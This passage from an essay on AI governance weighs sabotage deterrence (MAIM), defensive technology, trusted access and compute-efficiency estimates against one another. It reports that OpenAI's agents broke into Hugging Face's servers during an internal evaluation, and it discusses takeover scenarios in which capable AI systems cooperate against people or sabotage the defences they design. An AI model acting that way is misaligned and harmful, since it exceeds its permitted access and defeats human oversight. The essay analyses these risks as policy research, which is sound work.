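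Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's centre, answered the main critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They add that intelligence agencies already have every reason to spy on AI companies, whose security is lax, and that MAIM would add inspections.

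This answers the charge that MAIM causes the danger, but it doesn't show that deterrence works when visibility is poor. Hendrycks and Khoja replace the assumption that spies can see enough with the assumption that governments will let inspectors in. A moratorium looked hopeless to Hendrycks and his co-authors because it lacked that same verification.

States have little reason to admit inspectors unless they fear sabotage, in which case they gain by proving that their data centres are harmless. Barnett and Scher also think that states could deliberately increase visibility until the standoff was stable. But the incentive only works on governments whose data centres are harmless. A government that was secretly running a recursion would rather hide it, so inspectors would have to be able to find undeclared sites.

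### Where the red line lies

An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a definite event. Delaney points out that the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that China never has an obvious moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do have a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They never said how devastating it would have to be, and still nobody has brought down the power grid. States can also clarify the line as they go, by talking or by starting with small acts of sabotage.

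Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a vague threat can deter, but it is less clear that this one would. An attack on a power grid is easy to recognise even when the exact threshold for retaliation is unclear, but a recursion may not be. They define a recursion as *fully* autonomous research, so a company whose staff still approved each experiment would not have crossed the threshold, even if AI did nearly all the work and progress was already very fast. Small acts of sabotage could establish an earlier threshold, provided the victim recognised them as warnings. However, the covert attacks they recommend, because these do less diplomatic damage, are the ones a victim is most likely to mistake for a bug.

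Abecassis argues that if a recursion led to superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals could see it begin and still be too late to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections would let states choose an earlier red line if necessary. The first answer replaces an assumption about red lines with one about the pace of AI research. The second is better, but an earlier line is harder to defend because it forbids work that looks useful and fairly safe.

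Peter Wildeford and Delaney make the opposite objection. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* restates the case for MAIM in four points, starting with the claim that superintelligence brings world domination. He and Delaney doubt that the United States or China could get far enough ahead for that, since the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

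These two replies imply that MAIM can work only within a narrow range of takeoff speeds. A recursion has to be fast enough to make a small lead decisive, but slow enough for the other side to notice and attack. Delaney thinks a takeoff of months to years fits. If progress is slower, China can keep up and has little reason to risk a war. If it is faster, China won't have time to respond. The fear of losing control widens the range somewhat, because a misaligned superintelligence would threaten China even if Chinese projects were close behind.

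### Whether the threat would deter

Within a week of the plan's release, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reviewed it for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that even a believable threat might not stop a determined government, because giving up a project leaves it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Abecassis makes a similar point.

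A simple calculation shows how serious this is. Let $V$ be what a government expects to gain from a successful project, $C$ the cost of the project, and $q$ the probability that sabotage stops it. If the government loses nothing else when sabotage succeeds, racing is better than halting whenever

$$(1-q)V > C.$$

If the prize is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to succeed at least 90% of the time to deter. Now suppose that the attackers also inflict a further loss $P$ on the government when they stop its project. The condition becomes

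$$(1-q)V > C + qP,$$

and if $P$ is as large as $V$, a success rate of 45% is enough. Deterrence can therefore rest on very reliable sabotage or on severe punishment, but severe punishment means going up the ladder towards war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would help even against a government that refused to stop. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. The government would also have to spend money on protection instead of research, and fortifying its data centres would reveal its intentions. They also don't believe a state facing such a response would continue at all costs.

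The first part answers the claim that MAIM would be useless, but only by lowering MAIM's aim from preventing superintelligence to slowing a project down. The last part asserts, without argument, what the critics dispute. A government that valued winning enormously, or thought its rival was about to win, might well continue its project.

Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state acting on poor intelligence could attack too soon, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. They again attribute the risk of a mistaken attack to the race. That answer is fair if the alternative is a race with no rules. Deterrence compares less well with a treaty, because under a treaty governments would at least have agreed beforehand what justified an attack.

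Under the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a country that saw a rival improving its defences would also have a reason to strike while it still could. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be very unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja see fortification as slow and visible, which gives others time to respond. But they accept that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. An agreement not to fortify AI projects would help if developers could keep it while protecting their models from criminals.

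### What remains of the nuclear comparison

Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because each side can still retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first. MAIM has no equivalent, so a country that disables its rival's data centres first may well gain an advantage. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI sabotage is harder to trace than a nuclear strike and that retaliation for it is less certain.

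Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong standard for judging MAIM. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it, and developers who expect it may not start a project. This reply answers most of the objection about retaliation and part of the one about tracing attacks. Tracing still matters for escalation, because a government that can't tell who attacked may hit back at the wrong country.

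However, if MAIM works differently from MAD, the long peace between nuclear powers is no longer evidence for it, and its supporters have to look at attempts to stop rival weapons programmes. Iran is a poor test because it had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a closer case, in which the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. American leaders saw a dangerous rival about to gain a revolutionary weapon and had the means to interfere, but they didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. One case is limited evidence, especially as a first atomic bomb didn't promise China dominance, but it counts against the second of Delaney's premises.

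States could use deterrence to protect AI projects rather than stop them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rivals could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. MAIM becomes weaker as those threats become more believable.

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would deter conflict by making AI infrastructure and the systems around it more resilient. Resilience reduces the temptation to strike first, but it also protects a country that is heading for superintelligence.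 Resilience is enough only if a country can survive a rival reaching superintelligence first, which Hendrycks and his co-authors deny.

### Wang's warning

Hendrycks still called deterrence the best option in his September 2025 reply. But his co-author Wang moved to Meta that year and now leads its superintelligence laboratory, which would be an obvious target under MAIM.

On 22 November 2026, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people's choices over the next year would have great consequences. A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that mathematicians were still checking the proof. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026),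 Wang argued that AI could soon automate its own research, because that research is much less intellectually demanding than such a proof. This doesn't quite follow even if the proof is correct, because Wang lists experimentation among the things that models still lack, and experiments are a large part of AI research.

TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unrestrained AI self-improvement. He had the same fear in 2025, but he now looks to industry to act on it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, said that voluntary pauses by industry could not change the race between states. In 2026 he asked the whole industry to leave its "default path". The next day he added that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called on all laboratories to use most of their compute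 to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI. Outsiders could check whether laboratories were doing this only if they could tell the two uses apart inside a data centre, which MAIM also requires.

Fithian, who co-wrote the hardwired pause, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in, Common Dreams reports. Wang's warning does not contradict MAIM. But if he is right about the timing, governments have very little time left to arrange the inspections and agreed escalation ladders that he and his co-authors wanted in order to keep the standoff from turning into a war.

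## Building defences instead of restricting AI

The treaties, pauses and threats discussed so far try to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, doubts that this can be done forever. He thinks somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can find every small group experimenting on its own chips, and he doesn't want to live under such a government. He would rather make the world harder to attack. Under his programme, d/acc, he wants to develop protective technology faster than harmful technology. The *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

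### What counts as defence

A technology is defensive in Buterin's sense if it works better for building and protecting than for destroying. He accepts that some cases are unclear. He sorts the work into four areas:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Communities that can survive without long supply chains, internet links that work in a war |
| Biological | Filtered air, ultraviolet lamps that kill germs, virus monitoring in sewage, vaccines that any hospital can make |
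| Cyber | Secure chips, software that isolates each program, mathematical proofs that code does what it should |
| Information | Fact-checks approved by people who usually disagree, prediction markets, personal AI that spots scams |

Cyber defence deals with cases where reasonable people can easily identify the attacker, such as someone emptying another person's account. Information defence covers less clear cases, such as a disputed claim on social media.

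*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, has one ending in which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with viruses that spread unnoticed. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. The combined factor of 18 would stop even measles from spreading, since one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune.

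This calculation holds only if the defences are nearly everywhere. If half of all infections happened in places without them, total spread would fall by only 47%, and each measles case would still infect at least six people. Buterin answers that the scenario gives superhuman technology to only one side. If the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install lamps and filters. That is a fair criticism of the scenario, but it assumes that people control the second-strongest AI.

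### Why he fears concentrated power

Buterin wants defences that don't depend on a central authority. He points to Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult, so the cantons could keep much of the power. Where attack is easy, people turn to a strong protector, who may never give the power back.

Buterin thinks AI would make such a protector much more dangerous. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refused orders, but a robot army wouldn't refuse. In 2023, when he was writing, OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He fears that AI could similarly let a five-person board rule a country, with surveillance so complete that no opposition could form. He takes this risk as seriously as misuse because such a catastrophe could be permanent.

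He distrusts MAGIC, the proposed international AI monopoly, for the same reason, and expects it would turn into a small world government. In each of nine online polls he ran, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any one company, government or international body monopolise it. The polls were small and reached mostly his own followers, so they are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

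Buterin doesn't think competition alone would keep power spread out. Ethereum's developers had to work deliberately to bring one program's share of the network down from over 70% to under 45%. The problem is worse with AI, because the strongest system could improve itself and increase its lead over the rest.

### Liability first, then a soft pause

The criticism Buterin (2025) found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that d/acc would be fine if there were fifty years to prepare, but that superintelligence might be only about six years away. In *d/acc*, he responds by asking what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence were perhaps five years away.

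He would start by letting people sue over harm done with AI. Users would bear most of the liability, because they decide what an AI does and because liability would lead them to prefer tools that follow instructions to systems that act on their own. Some users could not pay or could not be identified, so the companies that build AI or offer it as a service would share the liability. He also suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment liable, which would give everyone with a server a reason to secure it. Under that rule, if OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's servers to harm somebody else, Hugging Face might have had to pay.

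Liability has obvious limits. Buterin considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI disaster, and they are largely beyond the reach of lawsuits. Courts also can't do much after a catastrophe that kills most people.

If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a secure chip that lets the machine run only if it receives a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one customer and spare another, or quietly exempt an army. The scheme would not cover laptops and other consumer hardware.

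If the world's total compute grew as fast as the compute used for top training runs, by a factor of 4.5 a year, a 90% cut would return it to its level a year and a half earlier, and a 99% cut to its level three years earlier. Finished models could still run, and someone with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher would keep between 100 and 1,000 of them. People using AI to repair software would also lose most of their compute, during the period when Buterin wants them to work quickly.

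Older machines would also lack the lock. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, unlocked chips would still make up a tenth of the stock after three years and four months, and 1% after nearly seven years. If superintelligence were five years away, governments would have less than two years to start if they wanted to cut the unlocked share to a tenth by then. Otherwise, they would have to find and replace old machines, as the treaties do.

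Buterin would use the soft pause when a nearly superintelligent AI started to do things that risked a catastrophe. His preference for defence therefore depends on slow progress or, if progress is fast, on a warning early enough to act on. MIRI's team want to halt now in large part because they expect no reliable warning. If Buterin agreed with them about warnings, his own argument would support earlier control.

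He has moved some way in that direction. In July 2025 he wrote that a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI, provided armed forces were not exempt. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports that in November 2026 he backed slower construction of data centres without waiting for a warning. He argued that better methods would let today's data centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two. The delay would therefore be short, and people could use it to "better harden the world".

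Even so, Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps. His rule of thumb is that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now in five years' time. This is faster than the threefold yearly fall that MIRI's team use. On either figure, people have to use the time these measures provide to build lasting defences.

### Buffers and resilience

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, applies similar reasoning to misuse in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She says that the best AI at any moment keeps getting more expensive to build, while AI with any fixed ability keeps getting cheaper. A terrorist who wants help with smallpox needs only a model that is good enough. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching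 anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the time after an ability first appears and before it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can teach power companies about the coming attacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile masks and develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

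A simple formula shows what sets the length of a buffer. If an ability first costs $C$ to train, the attackers can spend $B$, and the cost falls by a factor $f$ each year, they can train it themselves after

$$T = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln f}$$

years. An ability that first cost \$100 million would come within reach of a group with \$100,000 after 6.3 years if the cost fell threefold a year, and after three years if it fell tenfold. But the group doesn't have to train anything if a developer publishes a model that has the ability, or if a thief leaks one. The buffer then lasts only until the release or the leak, so it depends heavily on what developers choose to publish and how well they guard the rest.

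Toner therefore supports keeping new models private for a while and testing them so that people know which abilities are coming. But she opposes trying to restrict a given ability permanently. She thinks buffers might fail if several threats arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made already available models much better at hacking. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

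*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm that a given AI ability causes once it has spread to a given extent. It proposed this as a complement to controls on developers, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give restriction a smaller role. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work around it. This slowness doesn't protect anyone from misuse, since an attacker can use AI without reorganising anything. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which they define in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) as a system's capacity to withstand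 harm and adapt to it.

Kapoor and Narayanan set a high bar for restrictions that anticipate harm instead of responding to it, that burden companies for what criminals do, or that bypass normal lawmaking. In the 1990s, the US government limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of those limits, and encryption made online banking possible. Nuclear controls have lasted longer because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and they see no equivalent for AI. They expect controls on AI to become steadily more demanding, and they warn that one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo them all at once.

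The best precedent for building defences instead of restricting AI is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to find its flaws. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders know their systems better and can test them more deeply. But a fuzzer only finds a flaw, and a person still has to turn it into an attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out the whole attack themselves, so the precedent covers only part of what AI now does.

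### What has to be true

All of these writers openly assume that dangerous abilities will spread whatever governments do. If an ability stayed too expensive for all but a few companies, controlling those companies would be easier than protecting every hospital and power station. Toner accepts this for the most advanced AI, where she thinks export controls may be useful.

Toner and the Princeton authors also assume the attackers are people. Human attackers still have to buy materials, run a laboratory and avoid the police, and defenders can interfere at each step. Buterin includes hostile AI among the attackers, so he needs stronger defences and a fallback.

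Kapoor and Narayanan also assume that defence can win if it has time, and that progress is gradual enough to provide that time. Their argument implies that people will use the time to build defences. Yet they admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires, such as budgeting, coordinating agencies and helping small organisations. This weakens their case considerably. They reject restrictions partly because governments would abuse or bungle them, but resilience depends on many more public bodies working well than restrictions do.

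Defences also need funding, and companies tend to underinvest in free vaccine designs and secure open software because these protect everyone, including people who contribute nothing. Buterin proposes new ways to fund such public goods and has given \$40 million to secure hardware, biodefence and cybersecurity, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. Protecting most of the world's buildings against airborne disease would cost far more.

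### Whether defence can keep up

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's treaty team, lists early help for defenders among the alternatives to a halt and rejects them all. The team think humanity could probably survive misuse, economic upheaval and even an AI-driven war, but not a misaligned superintelligence. They also object that attack may take fewer resources than defence.

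Defence is difficult partly because of what *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the "many-to-one" problem. A defender has to protect every weak point, but an attacker needs only one. If a country has 1,000 vital systems and each has a 99.9% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

The same arithmetic can apply to attackers. A biological attack requires several steps, and failing at any of them ends it. If five barriers each independently stopped half of all attempts, only one attempt in 32 would succeed, but 100 attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. If each barrier stopped nine attempts in ten, that chance would fall to about one in a thousand. Moderate improvements to several barriers can therefore matter more than perfecting one. The calculation no longer holds if a single AI can help the attacker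 past all five.

Defenders can also lose during the transition even if they would win in the end. Buterin expects that software developers will eventually use AI to find every serious bug before releasing a program, but he concedes that attackers would find many bugs first if they alone had the AI. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Those sites recovered, but an engineered virus might kill millions of people before a vaccine was ready.

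The best reply for Buterin's side is that a halt or a pause would have this problem too. MIRI's limits on compute weaken as methods improve, and the treaty doesn't stop people from using dangerous models that are already public. Governments would need filters, vaccines and secure software under any of the plans, and a slowdown would give them more time to put these in place. Toner and Buterin both accept some delay for this purpose. I find no good reason to choose between defences and delay when the threat is human attackers, and the dispute there is over how much delay defenders need.

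Building defences is a much weaker answer to a superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a system as far above people as people are above ants would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Buterin replies that a defence doesn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. But that risk would deter an AI only if it had something to lose by attacking and could wait without losing much.

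Buterin's defences also work only if local authorities outside the hostile AI's control run physical security, and the AI can't hack them all at once or persuade people that they need no defence. The defenders' own AI systems would have to be trustworthy as well. If the most capable systems were cooperating against people, they could design defences that failed when needed. Buterin acknowledges that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else.

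He therefore wants powerful AI to spread enough to maintain a balance. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if many actors have their own superintelligence and cheap weapons exist, each actor endangers everyone, so somebody has to stop the others beforehand. This follows if such weapons exist and no affordable defence does, but nobody can yet show that this is the case. In the discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, including the defensive work people could begin now. The scenario would need to explain who runs the second-strongest AI and why that AI stays on the human side.

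### Trusted access in 2026

In 2026, developers began to use a buffer deliberately by giving selected users access to strong hacking abilities before the public. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let chosen organisations use its Mythos model to find and repair flaws in their software. This is close to what Toner had proposed. It gives a head start only to the defenders the developer selects. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies lack the staff to defend themselves even with good tools.

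Defenders had a real gap between open and closed models to use. In July, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. iProUP reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2%. The difference in scores doesn't show how many months defenders have, and Kapoor and Narayanan say open models generally lag by only a few months. K3 had already overtaken the previous month's best open model.

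Moonshot deliberately left advanced offensive hacking out of the training data for its next version, Kimi 3.1. Buterin supported this because it restricts what a model can do rather than who may use it. He fears a world of identity checks in which people become second- or third-class citizens according to their nationality and credentials. His objection also applies to trusted access, since somebody has to decide whom to trust. But removing an ability for everyone can hurt defenders, who need to know how an attack works to test their systems. The approach also depends on every other developer doing the same and on nobody restoring the ability through further training.

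The defence programme's two aims are in tension here, because a long buffer against criminals requires the best models to stay well ahead of the public ones, while a balance of power against a runaway AI requires others to stay close behind the leader. Several rival developers of similar strength could provide both if they all delayed public release, but that would leave power with a handful of companies, which Buterin also wants to avoid.

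Trusted access also does not prevent harm that starts inside a developer's own systems. Lawfare warned in 2026 that rules focused on release therefore miss some of the most serious future risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so defenders had no time to prepare.

The hardest test of this approach so far came in December, when American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the government and companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to resist quantum computers. He was still waiting for details, but he thought such discoveries could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. The warning gives defenders time to replace vulnerable codes, but it can't protect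 messages already intercepted and stored if the old codes fail.

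## How much compute a dangerous system needs

Treaties, chip controls and sabotage work only if a dangerous system needs more chips than a developer can hide, for as long as the policy lasts. That depends on how much compute such a system would need with today's methods and how fast that amount is falling.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need today. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP. Researchers can estimate from past models how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, but their central estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty.

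### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The threefold yearly fall that MIRI used for its treaty comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Anson Ho works at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. He and his co-authors started from a scaling law in which a model's error $L$ at predicting text depends on its number of weights $N$ and the amount of training text $D$:

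$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $E$ is the error that no model can avoid. They replaced $N$ and $D$ with "effective" amounts that grow every year, so that a model with better methods counts as a larger model trained on more text, and fitted the growth rates to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

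This estimate covers only pretraining, and only the period before reasoning models appeared. It also assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which could make it much too high or too low.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 tests into a single capability score $C$ for each of 179 models. They related it to training compute $F$ by

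$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $k$ is how much capability extra compute buys and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. On average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year. The range runs from 1 to 50, mainly because $k$ depends on only twelve models. Two of the families imply a fall of four or five times a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twenty, and Ho and colleagues don't know why.

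Aaron Scher, a co-author of MIRI's treaty, used a simpler method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he got a median fall of 16 times a year and a weighted average of about 60. The estimates for individual levels range from 2 to 30,000 times a year, since each line has between two and eight models on it. Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

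In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were inflating the estimate. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44× per year but the median stayed at 16×. The estimate has other problems, since developers increasingly train models to do well on these tests, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they run.

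Ho later reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out any of the central estimates, but a rate below twofold looks unlikely while research is unrestricted.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The estimates also measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly others can match an existing ability with less compute. The two studies Ho led try to measure how much methods have improved in general, which also determines how far a developer could surpass today's best models with the same compute.

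Catch-up is faster partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. Ho and colleagues leave out models they know to be distilled. Scher includes them because developers normally use existing models to build new ones.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar gap among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, and the drop was nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If those declines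 took about two years, they equal yearly reductions of roughly 7-fold and 90-fold. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whose models to count.

The slower rate is more relevant to a treaty that stops training before anyone has built a dangerous system, because developers would have no such system to learn from. The catch-up rate matters for keeping an existing ability away from terrorists, or for estimating how long defenders have to prepare. It would also matter under a treaty if a developer had trained a dangerous model before the halt and others could access it.

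### A worked example

MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. At $10^{15}$ operations a second and half utilisation, they perform

$$16 \times 0.5 \times 10^{15} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{23}$$

FLOP a year. They would need four years to reach the treaty's limit of $10^{24}$. (MIRI's own figure of two years implies twice this speed.)

Suppose a dangerous system would take $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP with today's methods, or 500 times the limit. If the requirement falls by a factor $f$ each year, a run at the limit could produce the system after $\ln 500 / \ln f$ years. The table gives this wait and the waits for two smaller efforts.

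| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s could do it in one year | Years until a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 16 times | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

A single H100 would perform $10^{22}$ FLOP in about eight months, so the last column is roughly when one chip could produce the system.

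The figure of $5 \times 10^{26}$ is only an illustration. If the true requirement were a hundred times higher, every wait would be 4.2 years longer at the threefold rate but only 1.1 years longer at the sixtyfold rate. A lower requirement would shorten the waits in the same way. At fast rates, even a large error in estimating how much compute a dangerous system needs therefore changes the date fairly little.

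All the rates also come from a period when researchers were free to publish and had more compute every year. The high rates might not continue for long. A tenfold yearly fall over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency. Ho finds this hard to believe given how similar their designs are, unless much of the gain came from better data.

### Whether better methods need more compute

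A treaty could last much longer than the table suggests if limits on compute also slowed the search for better methods. The main evidence for this comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with various innovations removed and found that most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design they replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times at $10^{15}$ FLOP to 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$.

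Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute budgets of 2023. They attribute 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save more compute in larger runs. On this account, measured efficiency rose largely because developers used a few good methods in ever larger runs. Gains that don't depend on scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year in efficiency. At that rate, better methods would take about seventy years to close the 500-fold gap.

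A forecast of seventy years is much too hopeful. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data, and they extrapolated from runs far smaller than those they wanted to explain. Researchers under a treaty might also discover another design as important as the transformer. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe were already available at about $10^{22}$ FLOP, which is within reach of an unmonitored cluster.

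Developers' experience partly supports the idea that research needs compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, so a ban on large runs would make it harder to find out which ideas work. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, where the leading model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period they studied.

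Ho, however, points out that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute. He thinks the more likely explanation is better data, including text written by other models and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A cap on training compute would do less to stop this kind of progress. Under MIRI's treaty, people could still use existing models to produce better training data unless the research restrictions prevented it.

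Compute therefore looks like a lasting constraint on developers who want the most capable model, but a short-lived one on those who only want to match what the leaders had a few years earlier. If today's leaders are already close to the dangerous level, a treaty has to account for the second group.

### How the rate affects each proposal

A fixed limit on training compute can delay a dangerous system, but not permanently at any of the rates in the table. The gap between the two limits in MIRI's treaty equals about four years of progress at the threefold rate used in the proposal, but only a year and a half at Scher's own best guess of twentyfold, published a month later. The treaty would then depend mostly on its restrictions on research. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

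If the compute needed to build a dangerous system fell threefold a year, the regular reviews in Miotti's treaty could probably lower the limit fast enough for several years. If it fell twentyfold a year, the limit would have to drop from $10^{24}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP in about three years. One H100 can perform $10^{20}$ FLOP in a little over two days at half utilisation.

The hardwired pause and Plan A are meant to last much longer, so they are more sensitive to the rate. If training GPT-6 Astra took 100,000 chips, five years later it would take 13 if the requirement fell sixfold a year, or about 400 if it fell threefold. If a shortage of chips slows research, that would help the hardwired pause more than Plan A, because companies keep adding chips under Plan A.

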